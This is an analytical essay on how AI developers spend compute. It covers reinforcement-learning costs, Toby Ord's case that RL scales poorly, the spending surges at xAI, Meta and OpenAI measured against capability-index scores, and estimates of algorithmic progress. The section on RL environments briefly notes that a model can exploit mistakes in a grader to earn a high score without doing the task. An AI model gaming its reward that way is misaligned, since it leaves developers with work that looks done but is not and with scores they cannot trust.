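The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained R1-Zero, a version that learned its reasoning by RL alone, for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and the R1 model itself for about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Preparing example data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports almost the same amount, $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The reasoning stage therefore added about 5% to the cost. The $295,000 excludes the trial runs that DeepSeek first made on a smaller model.

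Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI relied on an outside estimate that R1's RL cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pre-training. That estimate was more than three times the figure DeepSeek published, and outsiders know even less about the American companies' RL spending.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train o1 or o3, but a chart from the o3 launch shows that o3 used ten times as much as o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 shown used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. A model with so little training in total would probably have failed.

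SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from RL and other post-training. If so, these releases are nearly a controlled experiment on the effect of post-training. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* says o3 was very possibly built on the newer GPT-4.1, in which case part of its gain came from a better base model.

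The largest known shift towards RL came with Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI says it used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* gives Grok 3 as the baseline. If RL took half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, it used at least 400 times as much compute as DeepSeek had used for R1 six months earlier. xAI also says it made its training six times as efficient and collected checkable problems from many more fields, so the extra compute can't account for the whole result.

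Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has gone further on a smaller scale by starting from existing base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same base model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training. For a later model, *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts additional training and RL at 85% of the total compute.

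| Model | RL compute | Compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 times o1's | Unknown, probably well below | Company chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 142,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero | About 5% | Company figures |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% | Company figure, converted by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
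| Grok 4 | Over 10 times the earlier amount | About equal | Company statement; ratio from a launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1's | More than equal, for all later training | Company statement |

Nvidia and Microsoft got good results from small RL budgets, but they had first trained their models on worked solutions generated by other companies' reasoning models. Those budgets therefore don't show how much it costs to advance the frontier.

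Developers also have to pay for RL environments, the software in which a model practises tasks. An environment might be a copy of a travel website, and each task comes with a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product like Slack about $300,000, while single tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000.

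The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If it all went to tasks at those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, so training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Compute is still the larger expense, but a developer that bought chips without enough good tasks would waste much of the money it spent on them.

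### Experiments on how RL scales

The companies' own figures don't show what an extra dollar of RL achieves, because models differ in many other ways. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this directly with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and set aside 1,000 problems that the model never practised on. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each of these 16 times, and they recorded how often it succeeded. They then fitted this curve:

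pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the pass rate rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the paper's best recipe. At that value, a model has made 10% of its eventual gain when C is a third of M, and 90% when C is three times M. This ninefold increase in compute produces four-fifths of the whole gain, and the next ninefold increase adds less than a tenth.

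Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that training recipes have different performance ceilings. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, much more than the difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs of the final recipe. Many other choices changed the speed of learning but hardly moved the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a company that suddenly multiplies its spending on the recipe it currently favours may be scaling the wrong one.

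A ceiling applies to one model and one training set-up, and developers can raise it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Similarly, Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found that the better a base model predicts text after pre-training, the better it does after RL. A developer facing diminishing returns from RL can therefore get more out of RL by spending on pre-training.

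It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. xAI's cluster supplies 100,000 GPU-hours in thirty minutes. The experiments also measured success on the same kind of problems used in training, although scores on a separate maths test rose too.

It is also unclear whether RL teaches models anything new. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL mostly selects among things a model can already do. If so, pre-training limits what RL can add, and a large part of the gain since 2024 was a one-off. But Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, ProRL, in which long RL training gave a small model solution strategies that its base model lacked. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to allocate the compute that models use for their practice attempts. A better allocation would produce more improvement per dollar spent on RL.

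### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the cheap gains from RL were nearly over by October 2025. He distinguishes the compute used for RL from inference compute, which a model uses to answer a question. RL makes a model somewhat better at the same answer length, but it also lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. In one early example, the reasoning was about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed most of the improvement.

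Ord compares the gains from inference and RL compute using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. This estimate fits a later chart, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold between the earliest version of o1 and o3.

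Under this rule, each tenfold increase in RL adds about 15 percentage points in the middle of the scale. The 250-fold increase in the earlier example would add about 36 points in a year. Once RL grows only fivefold a year, it would add about ten points a year.

Ord also compares RL with pre-training, which grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in pre-training improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching one GPT generation takes a million times more RL compute. He thinks companies had already increased RL about a millionfold by October 2025, while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million.

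Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for these rates is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older standard method, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while RL was such a small part of its costs.

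The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls over time, by a factor of five to ten a year according to a very rough estimate from Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

These objections weaken Ord's figure of 10,000, but his point about the budget doesn't depend on it. Increasing RL compute tenfold raises total training compute by 9% if RL starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if RL starts at half. Better algorithms can increase what the money buys, but no company can get another fiftyfold increase in RL compute by moving money from pre-training.

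### Whether progress slowed

Matheus Popst, commenting on a forecast of AI progress, suggested that the acceleration since 2024 might be temporary for this reason. He argued that companies had started from very low baselines and were scaling up methods that are expensive to scale. He doubted that AI was already speeding up research, because the ECI had begun to rise faster at least 18 months before coding tools became good enough to help researchers much. He also thought that companies had made one-off gains by paying experts to write better training data, and that longer reasoning would become too slow and costly to extend much further.

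One of the forecasters replied that he had allowed for this by assuming a slower underlying trend than the latest data showed. He doubted that longer reasoning explained most of the gains. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of around ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can handle tasks of more than two hours.

If Popst is right, the slowdown should have started soon after RL reached a large share of training compute. xAI apparently reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. But the frontier rose as fast between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) as it had before GPT-5.

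Reasoning models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for other models. As a rough estimate, if the extra eight points came entirely from RL, in proportion to the number of times its compute doubled, then a drop in RL compute growth from 250-fold to fivefold a year should reduce that contribution to a little over two points. The total pace should then slow from 14 to about eight points a year. At that pace, the frontier would have gained about seven points from August 2025 to June 2026. It gained 12.5, and the difference is larger than the three-point margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score.

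This counts against the idea that moving money into RL explains the whole acceleration. It is weaker evidence against a smaller role for RL, because the leading companies may not have reached the limit until early 2026, and a few months of slower progress would be hard to see. Other sources of progress could also have taken over. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its problems with pre-training, and RL methods have probably improved. If companies keep finding new methods to expand, the gains from each method could slow in turn while the index continues in a straight line.

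Comparing models with the same base gives a cleaner test. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and released them two months apart in spring 2026. According to Cursor, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on a public test of command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 63.2% on the company's own harder coding tasks, up from 52.2%. RL and related training could evidently still produce sizeable gains when they already used most of the compute. But outsiders don't know how much more compute Composer 2.5 used, so they can't tell whether returns were falling.

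Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. A company that already uses most of its compute for RL has little room to raise that share, so increasing the total is the expected next step.

Popst also argued that gains from RL don't spread well to other abilities. As an example, he cited Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating of 1,033, well below the 1,500 of a modest club player. The lack of any acceleration on WeirdML V2, which Epoch AI says recent RL has not targeted, fits this view. If RL has to improve models on one kind of task at a time, some kinds could still be underfunded long after RL as a whole has received its full share of spending.

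### Which methods may be underfunded now

Office work is the best-documented candidate. Barber and Denain found that maths and coding dominated early RL, and that demand is now growing for tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that involve several programs. If one of these areas receives 1% of RL compute, its share could grow fiftyfold without any increase in total RL compute. Any jump would probably be confined to that kind of work, and might barely affect ECI scores.

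More money may not produce good tasks quickly, because they are hard to make. A model can exploit mistakes in a grader to earn a high score without doing the task, so builders have to revise their graders many times. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while expanding, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its release. Popst considers it one of the abilities AI still needs before it can matter more than the internet did. Cursor already does a limited form of it by using customers' interactions as scores for RL and releasing an improved model several times a day. But this improves one shared model, and is still some way from a system that learns a particular job as an employee would. Popst also mentions world models, which learn to predict how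 an environment will respond to actions. He says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spends most of his time on them, though this is only weak evidence of how much the company spends on them.

Robotics would be a harder test of the theory. A software company can run thousands of RL attempts in parallel in a data centre, but each attempt on a robot takes real time and working parts. More money would buy more robots but wouldn't make each attempt faster. Simulation gets around some of these limits, but only if skills learned in it also work on real machines.

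The leading developers don't publish what share of their compute or staff goes to continual learning, world models or robotics, so outsiders can't calculate how far these methods could grow. One of the few figures available is the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on RL environments. Its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so over a full year it might spend about a tenth as much on environments as on that compute.

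A small share can also mean that a method isn't ready. A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, and several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. RL on hard maths would therefore have achieved little with the weak language models of 2019, however much a company spent.

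## Companies that raised spending abruptly

If a sudden rise in spending makes models much better, a company that suddenly spends much more should gain on its rivals. xAI and Meta are the clearest cases of such a rise since 2023. Both were behind the leaders when they raised their spending, and the leaders' progress over the same months gives a rough idea of how much xAI and Meta would have improved without the increase.

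How far behind a model is can be measured in points, as the gap between its score and the ECI record on the day of its release, or in months, as the time since any company first reached its score. The figure in months can mislead because the record moves in steps. xAI's Grok-2 scored 130.8 in December 2024, less than a point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from nearly six months earlier. Its lag was still only three months, because the record stayed at 130.0 until September, when OpenAI's first reasoning models raised it to 136.6.

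### xAI and the Colossus data centres

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company began building in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Heffernan's *SpaceX* repeats the company's claim that it turned an old Electrolux factory into the Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, xAI bought the site for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had it running in January 2026, although satellite images suggested that it had enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, not the gigawatt Musk had announced. xAI moved this fast partly by using gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over the turbines, which it says xAI installed without the necessary permits.

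Rapid gains followed the first surge. Grok-2 was 5.9 points behind the record in December 2024, and Grok 3 was still 5.6 points behind the following April. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was 0.6 points behind, well within the margin of error. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI ranked it above every model then available except o3-pro. From December to July, xAI's best score rose at a rate of 28 points a year, twice the frontier's pace.

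xAI then lost ground while its computing capacity more than tripled. Heffernan reports that the chips in its data centres could draw 0.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. Grok 4 came out nine days after the first of those dates. Grok 4.5 came out eight days after the second, and was 8.6 points behind. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, in August 2026, xAI gained only 8.5 points a year.

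This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because Colossus 2 had been running for only six months when Grok 4.5 appeared, and xAI had already begun to recover. By Epoch AI's scores, a beta version of Grok 4.3 was 9.4 points behind in April and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points behind in August. But computing power wasn't the only thing that changed. Grok 4.5 was also the first model that the company trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). xAI also does better on another index. iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 tied with an OpenAI model that is five points ahead on the ECI.

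The leaders were also expanding. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. xAI more than tripled its capacity in a year, but this did little more than keep it from falling further behind in compute.

Competitors now rent a large part of xAI's computing capacity. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, spent $16.4 billion in capex on its AI business in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month, and Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from October. The two deals cover about 330,000 GPUs, and Musk put the total in the two data centres at 780,000 at the time. SpaceX's capex therefore overstates the computing capacity available for Grok, because it includes chips that train or serve Claude.

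Musk doesn't claim that xAI has caught up with the leading AI developers. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which was still in training, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He expected Grok 5 to surpass Opus 5.5 in two or three months but gave no test results.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta was close to the frontier before its spending surge. In July 2024, its largest Llama 3.1 model was one point behind the record. Nine months later, Maverick, the best released version of Llama 4, was 11.6 points behind.

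Much of that gap existed because Maverick was not a reasoning model. It was only 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points in under a month by adding reasoning to a model with almost exactly Maverick's score, and this added only about 5% to the original training cost. Meta could therefore have closed a good deal of the gap without a surge in spending.

Meta raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. In June 2025 it also invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

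The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 152.6. Meta's best score had risen by 19.5 points in a year, compared with 13.9 for the record, so Meta had closed about half of the gap and was six points behind. The gap then stopped narrowing. Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, was 7.3 points behind, although the scores are too uncertain to tell whether the gap widened.

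Meta replaced its leadership, reorganised its researchers and bought more chips at about the same time, so we can't tell from the scores which of these changes helped. The timing also makes the surge in spending look more effective than it was. Llama 4 was unusually weak by Meta's standards, and a company that overhauls itself after its worst result will probably do better next time whatever it does.

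Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026. *Meta-Aktie* puts it at $34.9 billion for the quarter, more than the cash its operations generated, and reports that Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion for the year. Some of this spending supports Meta's older business, which uses AI to recommend posts and sell advertising.

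### GPT-4.5 and a bet on pre-training

OpenAI was already a leader when it made GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and it put most of the extra compute into pre-training. The model used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. That increase was below the industry's long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, at which the largest training runs would have grown about 23-fold in the two years between the models. But it was large compared with the increases in other leading models, since most of the best models released after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

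GPT-4.5 came late. Many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build it. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute for the run. OpenAI had to change some of its software to train across several clusters at once. The team also said that compute no longer limited the best models it could produce. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* takes this to mean that good data had become scarcer than compute.

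GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, the highest of any model without reasoning. That was about two points above the trend for such models, which is within the margin of error and equivalent to about four months of progress at their slow pace. It was also five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 also cost customers 10 to 15 times as much as GPT-4o.

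Whether pre-training disappointed depends on what one expected from it. tmychow measured the effect of scale on eight Llama 3 models, which differ little in method because Meta released them within eight months. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that relationship predicts, or slightly better. Results on the ECI are similar. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 13.6 points more than the 8-billion one and used about 50 times the compute, if both trained on the same amount of text. That is eight points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, but it also benefited from two years of improvements in methods.

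Both figures are below the 15 points that Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies for a tenfold increase in compute. Enlarging a model without giving it more text is inefficient, so the Llama comparison probably understates what a well-planned run would gain. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points. Still, eight points is about seven months of progress at the recent frontier pace, so if all the extra compute goes to pre-training, expecting a tenfold larger run to give a lead of ten months or a year looks optimistic.

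GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150, 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which includes RL. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, with Anthropic ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore chose a smaller model, even though it had billions of dollars to spend on compute.

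OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising steeply, and it probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's score is almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, so it was not a jump for the field.

### Reaching the frontier and passing it

The table gives each company's distance from the ECI record before and after its surge.

| Case | Surge | Model that followed | Behind the record before | Behind the record after |
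|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 | 2024: 200,000 GPUs in 214 days of building | Grok 4, about a year later | 5.9 points, 3 months | 0.6 points, 3 months |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | From March 2025: 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year | Grok 4.6, 17 months after xAI bought the site | 0.6 points, 3 months | 6.3 points, 6 months |
| Meta | 2025: capex up 84%, new division | Muse Spark, 10 months after the hiring began | 11.6 points, 7 months | 6.0 points, 5 months |
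| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | By early 2025: 10 times GPT-4's pre-training compute | GPT-4.5, two years after GPT-4 | Held the record (o1) | 5.0 points, 2 months |

None of these surges took a company past the frontier. Of the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record up to June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. In September, OpenAI raised the record again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, run at its most expensive setting, led a different index, made by Artificial Analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

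A company that is catching up has an easier task than a leader. It knows which methods worked, because rivals have published some of them and sell products that demonstrate the rest, and it can skip many of the failed experiments that make up much of a leader's R&D spending. Money is very useful at that stage, because the main thing the company lacks is often the hardware to carry out a known plan. Once it is level with the leaders, it has to find its own improvements, and more chips help less. xAI's record fits this account well, since it gained 28 points a year while catching up and 8.5 points a year afterwards.

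Catching up may not require a surge in spending. Moonshot, a Chinese company also founded in 2023, has a far smaller budget than Meta or SpaceX, but its Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly more than Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored the following month. The margins of error overlap, so Moonshot may not be ahead, but the two richer companies have no visible lead over it despite spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Their spending may have other benefits, such as the capacity to serve far more customers.

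xAI's rapid progress did not change the frontier trend, because Grok 4 did nothing that OpenAI's models hadn't done a few months before. Still, xAI went from nothing to within a point of the record in about two years, which is very fast for a company. That is important evidence of how quickly a new entrant, such as a government, could build a competitive model. An extra competitor can also push the leaders to move faster. Epoch AI partly attributes the timing and design of GPT-5 to pressure from rivals, though those rivals were already at the frontier.

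Three companies are too few to estimate precisely how spending affects capability. They differ in talent and management, and every serious competitor was raising its spending at the same time, so there is no comparison group. xAI and Meta could also copy known methods, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a leader suddenly gets far more compute than its peers.

Anthropic may soon raise its compute spending abruptly. Its payments to SpaceX could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to BusinessToday's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Its total compute spending averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of the year. If Anthropic keeps its other suppliers, its compute spending would roughly triple in less than a year, though it can cancel the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice after early 2027.

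## Studies that separate compute from algorithms

xAI, Meta and OpenAI changed their methods, staff and hardware at the same time, so their results can't show how much the hardware contributed. Researchers have tried to answer this statistically, by dividing the progress of hundreds of models into a part that larger training runs explain and a part that better methods explain. A large share for compute would make a sudden rise in spending look promising, and a large share for methods would make it look less so. But experiments published in 2025 suggest that much of the gain credited to better methods appeared only because training runs became larger.

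### The residual method

Economists explain growth by working out how much extra output the growth in labour and machinery should have produced, and crediting the rest to technology. They call this remainder the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Cunningham and colleagues write the equivalent for AI as:

C = A × T

T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and C is capability, which one can express as the compute a fixed older method would need to produce an equally good model. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers estimate C and T and divide C by T.

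Suppose a developer's 2024 model uses ten times as much compute as its 2022 model and performs as well as the 2022 methods would have with 90 times as much. C has risen 90-fold and T tenfold, so A has risen ninefold, or threefold a year. Because A and T multiply, researchers use logarithms to compare their shares of the gain. Compute accounts for ln(10) ÷ ln(90), or 51%, and algorithms account for the other 49%.

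The figure of 90 is an estimate, based on a scaling law, of what the extra compute would have achieved with unchanged methods. If the true figure was 40, algorithms improved only twofold a year. The remainder credited to algorithms also includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as cleaner training data, and any errors in the compute estimates.

The result can also depend on the chosen level of performance. In image recognition, one team found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. Early methods might never have reached a harder target, so algorithms would have received nearly all the credit.

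### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

The estimate that most later work starts from covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models on standard texts and fitted a scaling law of this form:

removable error = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the amount of training text. The study then let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and found the growth rates that best fitted the results. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. The 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly saving of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Compute still contributed more than algorithms, because it grew by about seven factors of ten while algorithmic efficiency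 grew by a little over four.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of its scaling formula on how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In some versions, better methods changed the exponents α and β, and so could help more at larger scales. These versions did almost as well as the one used for the main results. The historical data therefore couldn't rule out that the value of an algorithm depends on the size of the training run.

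Those tests measured only how well models predict text after pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used an early version of the ECI, which also captures later stages of training. Their formula is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimates of k come from comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, because Meta used the same recipe within each family and varied mainly the models' size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly saving in compute is then e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold.

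That figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. A lower k suggests that extra compute helps less, so more of the past gain must have come from algorithms. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold saving each year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold saving. Including statistical error widens the range to between no saving and a fiftyfold saving.

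Estimating k from all models at once gives 0.22 and a saving of only 2.7-fold a year. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this estimate attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. The same problem affects Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, which also comes from a comparison across models. With the average k from the Llama families, a tenfold larger run adds 0.39 units of capability. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the run would be about eight months ahead of trend, rather than a little over a year. Using each of the three families separately gives a lead of six to ten months.

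Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried two more direct methods. First, they grouped models of similar capability and tracked the least compute needed to reach that level. It fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They then compared models with similar training compute and found that capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

They trust these methods less than the main one because each group contains few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction over a year gives 5^12, a more than 200-million-fold reduction in the compute needed for the same performance.

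The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and estimates catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers can train on the outputs of stronger models, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to train those stronger models. Newer models may also have seen more material that resembles the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer. The figure is therefore more useful for judging how quickly a company like xAI can catch up than how quickly the leaders advance.

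The table shows what each estimate implies for a training run ten times the normal size, if training compute normally grows fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, and the tenfold figure is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in compute | Lead from a tenfold larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
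| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 10 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The whole training process | 3.5-fold | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | The whole training process | Possibly 10-fold or more | 7 months or less |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 5–6 months, if it also applied to the leaders |

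Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 20, but the leads they imply differ only by a factor of two, because the lead depends on the logarithm of the rate. None of the estimates supports a lead of several years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three of the lower estimates, all between threefold and fourfold a year, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI thinks relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. If so, companies can buy part of the progress that compute doesn't explain.

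### Two innovations that help more at larger scale

The estimate for 2012 to 2023 implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual innovations behind this gain. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a modern system with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the system then needs to perform as well.

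Most innovations had small effects. In a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (the step that makes a network's response non-linear) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a better rule for adjusting the model during training reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals.

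Multiplying the gains from the individual changes, including the switch from an older type of network, gives 21.7, but all the changes together also produced a smaller gain, of only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern system than in the system it came from, so swapping in old parts one at a time exaggerates the value of the modern ones. Even with published estimates for better data and two other improvements included, the total was only about 76, or 290 times too small.

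They then tested whether some innovations help more at larger scale. They trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017, at a range of sizes. The removable error fell as follows:

transformer: error ∝ compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

The difference looks small, but its effect grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, even an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Early and modern transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent, so the improvements tested between them save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

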